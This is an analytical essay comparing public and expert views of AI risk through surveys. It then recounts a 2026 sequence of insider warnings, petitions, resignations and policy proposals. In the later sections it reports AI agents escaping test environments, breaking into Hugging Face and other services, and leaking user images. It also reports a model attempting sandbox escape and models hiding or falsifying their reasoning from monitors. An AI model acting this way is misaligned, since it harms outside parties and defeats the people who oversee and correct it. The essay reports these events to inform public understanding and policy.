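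Anyone judging a channel therefore needs an estimate of the risk itself, based on the best evidence, as well as the two sides' opinions. A new technology may have no accident record to provide that estimate, but we can still ask whether the evidence that changed people's minds could have come out the other way. The mice that swallowed polyoma DNA might have fallen ill, for example, and scientists would then have had to tighten the rules. An advertising campaign, by contrast, would have reassured people just as well if the technology had been dangerous.

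## How far apart insiders and the public are on frontier AI

Nobody seems to have asked the public and the people who build frontier AI the same questions about its risks. Several surveys compare the public with AI experts, but few of those experts work for the companies that build frontier AI. The results also conflict. In 2024, American experts were more than three times as likely as the American public to expect AI to be good for the United States. In 2026, another group of experts thought a deadly or very costly AI disaster much more likely than the public did.

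### Who counts as an expert

Insiders here are staff at frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They use models before release and see test results that their employers keep private. Most other AI researchers count as outside experts.

Surveys of AI experts mostly reach experts outside the AI companies. Pew Research Center recruited its experts from the authors and speakers at AI conferences. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes company staff, but *Introducing LEAP* counts only 20 people from five leading AI companies among more than 300 experts, or about 6%.

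### Experts see more benefit

Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. It found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 25% of the experts were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 56% of the public. About important decisions, 51% of the experts and 13% of the public were willing to trust AI. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the results in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin.

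The two groups did not even agree on how much people use AI. Nearly 80% of the experts thought that Americans interact with it at least several times a day, compared with 27% of the public. The experts may be right, since people don't always notice the AI in a spam filter or a map app, and when they don't notice it, they can't count it as a benefit.

The London survey, which 4,260 researchers in 92 countries answered in June and July 2024, found a similar gap. Only 9% of the researchers said that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public. Fewer than 1% of the researchers, but 36% of the public, thought AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives. The public answered about a year earlier, in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics, and most of the researchers did not live in Britain. However, O'Donovan and colleagues found that the British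 researchers did not differ much from the rest.

The two groups were much closer on harms. Both chose the same top three from a list: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. Their next choices differed, with the public choosing worse customer service and the researchers choosing less social contact. The survey shows that researchers and the public worry about the same kinds of harm, but not whether they expect the same amount of it. Two people can both tick "cybercrime" while one expects a few more scam emails and the other expects hackers to shut down a hospital.

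Pew's survey and the London one are both more than two years old. Their respondents were judging the models of 2024, so neither survey shows what researchers think of the much more capable models that companies have released since.

### How much a risk counts

In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) looked at how people combine risks and benefits into an overall opinion. They wrote 71 short scenarios about what AI might do in the next ten years, such as "creates many jobs" and "considers humans as a threat". They asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to each rate a random 15 for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and whether the development would be positive or negative overall.

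The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more useful, and felt more positive about them. Brauner and colleagues then used regression, a statistical method that finds the weights with which some ratings best predict another:

overall rating ≈ constant + (b × benefit) − (r × risk)

The public's r was about half of b, while the experts' was about a third. Suppose everyone agrees that a scenario has a benefit of 4 and a risk of 10. With b set to 1 and the constant set to zero, the public's overall rating is 4 − (10 ÷ 2) = −1 and the experts' is 4 − (10 ÷ 3) ≈ +0.7. The two groups reach opposite verdicts because they weigh the same risk differently, like the engineer and the neighbour who gave different weights to a nuclear catastrophe.

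Benefit counted for more than risk even among the public. If the weights describe how people actually think, a company could win more support by making AI one point more useful than by making it one point safer. This would fit the recent history of nuclear power, in which support rose as people valued the electricity more.

But the weights may partly reflect the wording. "Useful" and "positive" are close in meaning, so ratings of the two would tend to move together even if people cared a lot about risk. People who like a technology also tend to rate it as both safer and more useful, which makes the two weights hard to separate. The expert sample is also small. Each of the 119 experts rated 15 scenarios, so the average scenario received only about 25 expert ratings, compared with about 235 from the public.

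### Experts expect more disasters

LEAP collects forecasts from its experts, 60 superforecasters (people who did very well in earlier forecasting tournaments), and about 1,400 members of the public. In May and June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

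The experts thought this harm more likely than the public did, and may also have been more worried about it. The obvious explanation is that experts expect AI to become more powerful than the public does. In the panel's first three surveys, in 2025, the public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. Experts gave a 63% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as electricity or the car, and the public gave 43%.

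The forecasts of much larger disasters show how much this can matter. The median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid up to 2030, and at 2% if it is slow. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work, and in the slow one it is only a capable assistant. Suppose two people accept both figures, but one gives rapid progress a 50% chance and the other gives it 10%, and ignore anything in between:

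first person's risk = (0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 2%) = 6%

second person's risk = (0.1 × 10%) + (0.9 × 2%) = 2.8%

The first person's estimate is more than twice as high, although the two agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be. Telling the second person about the dangers of very powerful AI would achieve little, because they already accept those dangers and doubt only that such AI is coming soon.

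Experts can be both more hopeful and more fearful about AI than the public. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luye Bao and colleagues, who surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. People who hold this view can't express it when a survey asks whether AI will be good or bad overall, because they have to choose one side or the middle.

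In spring 2026, LEAP asked a question similar to Pew's about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of the experts expected a positive effect, almost the same share as in Pew's survey. But 42% of the public also expected a positive effect, compared with 17% in Pew's survey.

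LEAP's results don't show that the public has warmed to AI, because its public panel consists largely of people who took an especially active part in earlier studies. The institute weights their answers to match the American population, but as with the feedback forms in the British debate on GM crops, weighting by age or sex can't correct for participants being unusually engaged. If the panel is also better informed than most people, its forecast of 35% for a major AI disaster may not be typical either.

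The panel is more useful for measuring change, because many of the same people answer again. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The experts' average rose more, which widened the gap from 0.68 to 0.81 points. The change is small, and the scale measures importance rather than danger, but the two groups show no sign of converging.

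Even the experts may be underestimating AI progress. The spring survey also asked people to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the public 3 hours. Before the survey closed in May, the testing organisation METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

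### Asking for a probability or a worry

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace. In late 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. In one question, it asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half of the respondents answered 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

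Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited, but he declined after reading the questions. He told the magazine that many of them were written from the point of view of people who already fear extinction, and that for some, respondents had to assume that someone would eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task. Not every AI researcher accepts that assumption.

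O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as if they could see the future, and hide how uncertain and varied their views are. They instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and let people answer in their own words. Only 3% of the researchers named existential risk, meaning a catastrophe that AI causes and humanity cannot reverse. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that the team valued these answers as evidence of how researchers perceive risk, not as predictions.

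The two results can both be true, though they are often set against each other. Suppose every researcher thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and a 90% chance of making fraud much worse. When asked an open question about their main worry, they might all name fraud and none would name extinction. It would still be wrong to conclude that they see no serious danger of extinction, since few people would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing.

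Existential risk was a minority concern among these researchers in 2024, but it was probably more common than the 3% figure, which depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team filed a reply that "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under "safety". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do almost any mental work a person can.) It had separate categories for the "eventual disempowerment of humans" and for worries about keeping AI under control. Adding existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety and disempowerment gives 12%, or a little less if some answers fell into more than one category. That is larger than any single category in the published list, but other worries also grow when combined, and nearly 25% of the answers mentioned some kind of misuse or overuse.

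Asking for a probability has the opposite weakness. A researcher who has never thought about extinction may write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The answer format can also matter enormously, as the earlier experiment with percentages and "1 in X" answers showed. Splitting the question into separate risks may also raise the total. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. That is hard to reconcile with the LEAP experts' 62% chance, by 2050, of an event that kills at least 50 people. The risks surely overlap, and the two groups of experts may have had different disasters in mind, but researchers should check whether the same people believe the total before adding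 up such answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario for AI progress best matched reality, and their average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But an expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario and one who was guessing would both have answered 23%, so the answers didn't give the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the report after readers pointed out the error.

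A better survey would ask the same researchers both kinds of question, with a random half getting the open one first. If those who saw the extinction question first named extinction as their main worry much more often, Dietterich's suspicion about the wording would be right. If the order made little difference, critics would need another explanation for the high probabilities.

Survey results can depend as much on who is asked as on the question. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on threats to humanity's survival surveyed people who were due to attend, and 59 let them publish their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. These leaders of the AI safety field have thought about the subject more than most people, but those who find the danger unlikely rarely choose to work on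 preventing it. One of the organisers accepted that they had invited people who largely shared a point of view. The question also covered every cause, not only AI, and some respondents counted a loss of control as disempowerment only if human values disappeared too.

Low response rates make surveys of researchers harder to trust. The London team analysed answers from about 4% of the people it had invited, and AI Impacts from about 14%. Suppose 35% of all researchers want to slow AI down, and they are twice as likely as the others to answer a survey about it. They would then be a majority of respondents, at 70 ÷ (70 + 65), or about 52%, even if everyone answered honestly.

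### The pace of development

In autumn 2026, pollsters asked less about whether AI is good and more about how fast it should develop. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This second result is weaker evidence of fear, because someone who thinks AI will never escape control can still want the government to make sure it doesn't.

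CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances and concerned about jobs.

AI researchers may now agree with the public. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the London survey two years earlier, about four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025).

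This suggests growing concern, but it doesn't prove that researchers changed their minds. Someone who is happy with the present pace could reject both "as quickly as possible" and "slow down". The newer question is therefore a stricter test of concern, and the true shift might be larger than the figures suggest. But alarmed researchers may have been more likely to answer, in which case the shift might be much smaller. Repeating the London question with the same method would settle this.

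People can also want a slowdown for different reasons. A truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed feared that self-driving trucks would take his job, while the headline of Sandle's article mentions systems that improve themselves. A law that slowed research might satisfy people with either concern for a while, but a law that only provided retraining for truck drivers would do nothing about self-improving AI. So agreement on the pace may be closer to a settlement than to a convergence of views.

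### Where the gap is now

Whether insiders or the public see more risk depends on the question, as it did with nuclear power and X-rays. Most of the "experts" in the table are outside experts.

| Question | Public | Experts | Year | Who is more worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI's effect on the United States over 20 years be positive? (Pew) | 17% yes | 56% yes | 2024 | The public |
| Are you highly concerned about job losses? (Pew) | 56% yes | 25% yes | 2024 | The public |
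| Do the risks outweigh the benefits? (London, with British public data) | 28% yes | 9% yes | 2023 (public), 2024 (researchers) | The public |
| Will AI make people worse at forming meaningful relationships? (LEAP) | 67% yes | 68% yes | 2026 | Neither |
| What is the chance of a major AI disaster by 2050? (LEAP) | 35% | 62% | 2026 | Experts |
| Is AI developing too fast, or should it slow down? (AP-NORC; Sandle) | 64% too fast | More than half for slowing or stopping | 2026 | Unclear, because the questions differ |

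The public worries more than experts do about jobs and sees less benefit from AI, while experts think a disaster is more likely. Both gaps could be real. The gap over jobs and benefits is better established, because Pew and the London team found it with different samples. The evidence for the gap over disaster depends on LEAP's unusual public panel.

Nobody has the figures to compare the staff of frontier companies with the public, and the evidence about them is contradictory. In the London survey, researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much, but the survey did not separate frontier companies from other firms. *Introducing LEAP* found hardly any differences between industry professionals and other experts, but it included only 20 people from the leading companies, too few to reveal a moderate difference. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has the signatures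 of 1,171 employees, but it is a petition, so it counts only the people who agree with it.

Company leaders' statements show that insiders are not always calmer than outside experts, though they are no substitute for a survey of staff. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. This put him closer to the worried public than to the experts on jobs. LEAP's median expert that year expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030.

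A proper comparison would start with a random sample of employees, drawn from staff lists that the companies would have to share with an independent pollster. With 500 answers, the margin of error would be about 4 points. The pollster would need to guarantee anonymity, report safety teams' answers separately, and include people who had recently left, since worried employees may be more likely to resign. A sample of the public would answer the same questions in the same weeks. The pollster should also match the two groups demographically, since 81% of the researchers in the London survey were men.

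The questions should cover the probability of each of several harms, the benefits, and the expected speed of progress. Staff should also say how much their answers depend on information they can't discuss outside the company. If those who rely most on private information were the most worried, the public would have a good reason to want that information. If private information made no difference to their answers, the staff's opinions would deserve about as much weight as those of well-informed researchers elsewhere.

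## How AI insiders' warnings reach the public

Pollsters cannot yet survey the staff of frontier AI companies, so the public has to learn what insiders think from petitions, resignations, executives' essays, company safety reports and leaks. Insiders used all of these in the second half of 2026, and much of what they said stemmed from one incident in July.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. An agent is an AI system that can carry out a task on a computer by itself. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that hundreds of agents had worked together to improve their performance on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI was evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, according to Alspach (2026) in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging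 Face Autonomous Hack*. The break-in injured nobody and did little economic damage.

Neither company knew about it at first, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). The public then heard about it in instalments:

- In mid-July, Hugging Face reported a security incident.
- On 21 July, OpenAI said that its own models had caused it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) recounts.
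- By 30 July, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had also got into four other services, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*.
- On 26 August, OpenAI published an official report. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, welcomed the transparency but wrote that real trust in the company's people would be better.

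The first public report therefore came from the victim. Insiders can't warn anyone about a failure they haven't noticed, even if they are free to speak. Publishing in instalments also meant that anyone who accepted OpenAI's account of 21 July had to revise their understanding nine days later. But if the company had waited for its full report, it would have said nothing for another five weeks.

In *OpenAI*, Muncaster (2026) reports that the company called the incident a "warning shot" to the world. Like Three Mile Island, it did little direct harm but had high signal value. Insiders disagreed about what it meant. Some at OpenAI told Axios that it was a one-off, because the test was unusual and involved an unreleased model. Other executives and safety researchers had limited confidence that companies could prevent such behaviour.

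Events in September made the first view harder to hold. OpenAI had paused training for two weeks in late July, according to a Fortune report relayed by Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. On 20 September another agent got out of its test environment. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but nobody stopped the training for two and a half hours. On 25 September the company disclosed dozens of cases in which agents had sent data to outside websites, including 53 images from ChatGPT users. It said it could not notify those users, although a breach notification law would normally require it to. The next day it paused training on its most capable models again, until it had better safeguards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face incident was still the most severe, so the later ones don't show that the problem was getting worse.

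### A petition and a resignation

Also in July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow this work.

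The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Someone could want the means to slow down while thinking a slowdown will probably never be necessary, so a signature is weak evidence of how large the signer thinks the risk is. Many signatories also risked little by signing, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed too.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Common knowledge is something that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. An engineer who privately wants a slowdown may keep quiet for fear of being the only one, and a thousand names from rival companies should remove that fear. The statement may have done more to inform insiders about each other's views than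 to inform the public about the risk.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. On 8 September he wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

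The researcher's argument was narrower than most of the headlines. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that the researcher called the companies' safety work inadequate under such competitive pressure, not fake. He also said that researchers see the danger but carry on because they expect a rival to go faster if they stop, and that private companies should not make this decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence.

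Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reports that Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested. The options would probably have been valuable, since Anthropic went public in November. Giving them up to say this is good evidence that he meant it.

Hubinger's reply is informative for a different reason. Resignations tend to leave a calmer workforce behind, but he is a senior researcher who chose to stay, and he gave a very high estimate. His estimate is still a personal judgement, and readers can't tell how much of it comes from unpublished test results, which would be a reason to defer to him, and how much from arguments that anyone could read and assess.

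### Chief executives ask for a slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He immediately committed Anthropic to the first step.

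Amodei's warning will be easier to judge than most because he gave a time frame. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because he was describing what a swarm could do, testers would have to measure whether the best models had come close to this ability by September 2027. The absence of such an attack by then won't alone prove him wrong.

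Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, but the two governments whose help Amodei most needed did not. A TechRadar feature, also called *Pacing the Frontier*, reports that President Trump refused to slow down because the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep that lead. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the calls as fearmongering.

### Safety reports and unnamed sources

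When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on how the model behaved in tests. The card for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 shows that the model tried to escape from a secure test environment in 1.5% of runs. Anthropic stressed that the model had no other way to complete the task in these tests. System cards help outsiders compare models, but the company chooses the tests and writes the report.

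The Axios report of 26 September contained much more than the companies had published. According to Mills, the companies and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Unnamed sources said that most of the incidents were not known to have caused any real-world harm.

That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests the companies ran. A model with an incident rate of 1.5% would produce 1,500 incidents in 100,000 runs and 15,000 in a million. Judging companies by the raw count would therefore penalise those that test the most. Some of the incidents happened outside tests, and a separate count of those by severity would be much more useful.

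In *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm*, published on 24 November, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen unnamed sources who said many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

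Axios spoke to two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story but a small number compared with the thousands of people who work at Anthropic and OpenAI, and reporters mostly hear from those who want to talk. The sources included employees of frontier companies, but also people outside Anthropic and OpenAI. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or more than half. The report also relies on what people said, whereas Frances Haugen's leak from Facebook included documents that outsiders could read. The companies' replies add some support, however, because neither company said that the fears were baseless, and Anthropic's spokesperson said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead".

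### Did opinion move?

Reuters and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,277 American adults over four days ending on 20 September, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. They found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since they began asking in March.

The rise is too small to show that opinion moved. If both polls had a margin of error of 3 points, the margin on the difference is about 4.2 points, so the true change could range from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 7. The record high is also weak evidence. If the pollsters had asked every month and opinion had never changed, the last of the seven polls would still have been the highest about one time in seven.

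August is also a poor baseline because the Hugging Face incident became public in July, and the 36% already includes anyone it alarmed straight away. The poll does show that the companies' calls for slower development reached the public, since 69% said they had followed news of them. It also found that 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, but respondents might have said the same in June.

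Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. That share had hardly changed since March, but this doesn't necessarily mean the summer's warnings had failed, because the insiders weren't warning about daily life. Someone could take Coxon seriously and still expect AI to be useful at work in the short term.

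The same poll found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This question is closer to the insiders' warnings, but a single result can't show whether public concern has changed. It also doesn't show how likely people think extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand may be just as concerned as Hubinger, because the loss would be so great.

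The best test would be to repeat a survey from before the incident, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's from May and June. Asking the same people again would show whether the public's estimate of the chance of a major AI disaster had moved from 35% towards the experts' 62%, and whether the experts' estimate had changed too.

Experiments can avoid the problem of timing, because researchers choose at random who sees a warning. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more concerned about them. So warnings can change opinion, at least for as long as a survey lasts, but reading a short headline is very different from following weeks of news about a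 real break-in.

A similar experiment could test whose warnings people believe. Researchers would give several groups the same text but tell each group it came from a different source, such as a chief executive, a current employee, someone who had resigned or a government tester. Another group would read nothing. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between any two groups would be about 4.4 percentage points, so the experiment could detect only fairly large differences.

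### Who could carry a warning?

A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% have a lot. People who distrust these leaders may still heed their warnings, depending on the reason for the distrust. Those who think executives hide dangers to protect sales should be more alarmed when one admits to a danger, while those who think executives exaggerate the power of their products should pay little attention. The poll doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of distrust.

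Distrust is a bigger problem for reassurances than for warnings. Both of these people would doubt a chief executive who said that new safeguards had solved the problem, because the company has a product to sell. So even if the danger passes, the companies will need someone else to tell the public. The biologists of the 1970s had the same difficulty when they tried to withdraw their own warnings.

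Former employees can speak more freely, but their information goes out of date within months. Evaluators embedded in the companies would keep their access to current information. Amodei suggested the testing organisation METR for this role, and compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that banks have those supervisors only because the government requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects that evaluators doing similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron.

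These are good objections to a voluntary scheme. By November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators had started work at Anthropic, and he wanted Congress to make them compulsory. A law would stop a company from sending its evaluators away when they became inconvenient. It would not fix the problem of pay unless it also funded the evaluators properly and barred them from joining the company for a few years. The public would probably support such a law, since 86% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

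### Are the warnings self-serving, or a distraction?

Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. The company was ahead of its rivals, so it had little to lose from a limit on the speed of AI development. Compulsory testing would mostly burden other companies because Anthropic already tested its models. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

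The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon wrote in his post, "This is not a marketing stunt". His denial alone doesn't prove it, but an employee who gives up his options to accuse the company of recklessness just before its share sale is unlikely to be part of a sales campaign. Some of the best evidence also came from people with no stake in OpenAI's image. They include Hugging Face, which was the victim of a break-in, and Australia's prime minister, who, according to Parekh, said that another incident involved databases run by the country's healthcare system.

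Karpf's argument weakens the case for Amodei's remedies more than it weakens his warning. Someone can believe the danger is serious and, for that reason, want people outside the industry to write the rules.

Other critics say that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as fraud and discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in their experiments and found that reading about catastrophic risks did not make people less worried about immediate harms. The Quinnipiac results also suggest that people still worry about misuse. When asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

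Lawmakers don't have time to address everything the public worries about, so the objection may be right about Congress even if it is wrong about voters. A law that limited the speed of AI research would not help someone who had lost money to AI-assisted fraud. But the distinction between present and future harms is less clear than it was. OpenAI's agents caused an ordinary breach of privacy when they put users' images online, and this happened because the company had failed to control them.

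### The older channels and their AI counterparts

Each of the channels that carried earlier disputes has a rough equivalent for AI.

| Historical channel | AI counterpart | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' pause (recombinant DNA) | OpenAI's two pauses in training | Voluntary, and limited to one company |
| Citizen panel (Cambridge, South Korea) | Public consultations run by AI companies | Advisory, and mostly about how chatbots should behave |
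| Inquiry and regulator (Three Mile Island) | Outside evaluators, government institutes and the White House accord | Mostly voluntary, with bills before Congress |
| Compulsory disclosure (data breaches) | California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act | Law, but reports go mainly to officials |
| Leak (Snowden, Haugen) | Staff who talk to reporters | Active, but with few documents |

The biologists of 1974 published a list of the experiments they wanted to defer, stopped before anything had gone wrong, and persuaded their whole field to join them. OpenAI paused after its agents had broken into other companies' systems, and it decided for itself when to resume, while its rivals could keep training.

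Citizens have had the least influence. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University ran a deliberative poll on chatbots with about 1,500 people in four countries. But while South Korea let a citizen panel make a decision about its reactors, no government appears to have let one decide anything about frontier AI.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which Amodei cites, is the closest equivalent to the Kemeny inquiry, but METR could not compel anyone to testify. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release. Their staff have no shares in the AI companies to protect, which should make them more credible than the companies, but these bodies have largely relied on the companies' agreement for access.

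On 29 September, Trump met the heads of the main AI companies at the White House. Six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. The nuclear industry also polices itself, through INPO, but it has a regulator that can shut down a plant.

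Congress could create such a regulator. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals as of 4 December, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, which would answer much of Karpf's objection. Amodei's outline for a law includes audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development.

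Compulsory disclosure is further along. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in qualified.

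The public will learn only part of what companies report under SB 53, because the state's yearly summaries, which start in 2027, will be anonymized. Breach notification laws, by contrast, require companies to write to the people affected. Kesari's results for data breaches suggest that telling a regulator may still be worthwhile.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The law might not have covered Coxon, who worked on training models, and it would not have covered a safety researcher who talked to Axios. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

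The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission's power to fine these developers and EU protection for people who report breaches of the act were both due to begin in August 2026.

### What is different about AI

Biologists could repeat the experiments that had calmed their colleagues, because any good laboratory could obtain the bacteria. Outsiders can't test a model that a company keeps to itself, though they can sometimes check what it has produced. An unreleased Anthropic model proved the Riemann hypothesis, for example, and mathematicians can go through the proof line by line. The proof is evidence of the model's power, but it doesn't show outsiders whether the developers can control the model.

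Even insiders may be becoming less able to tell what their models are doing. Researchers used to monitor a model by reading the reasoning it wrote out before it acted. The sources in the November Axios report said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. An evaluator with full access would have the same difficulty.

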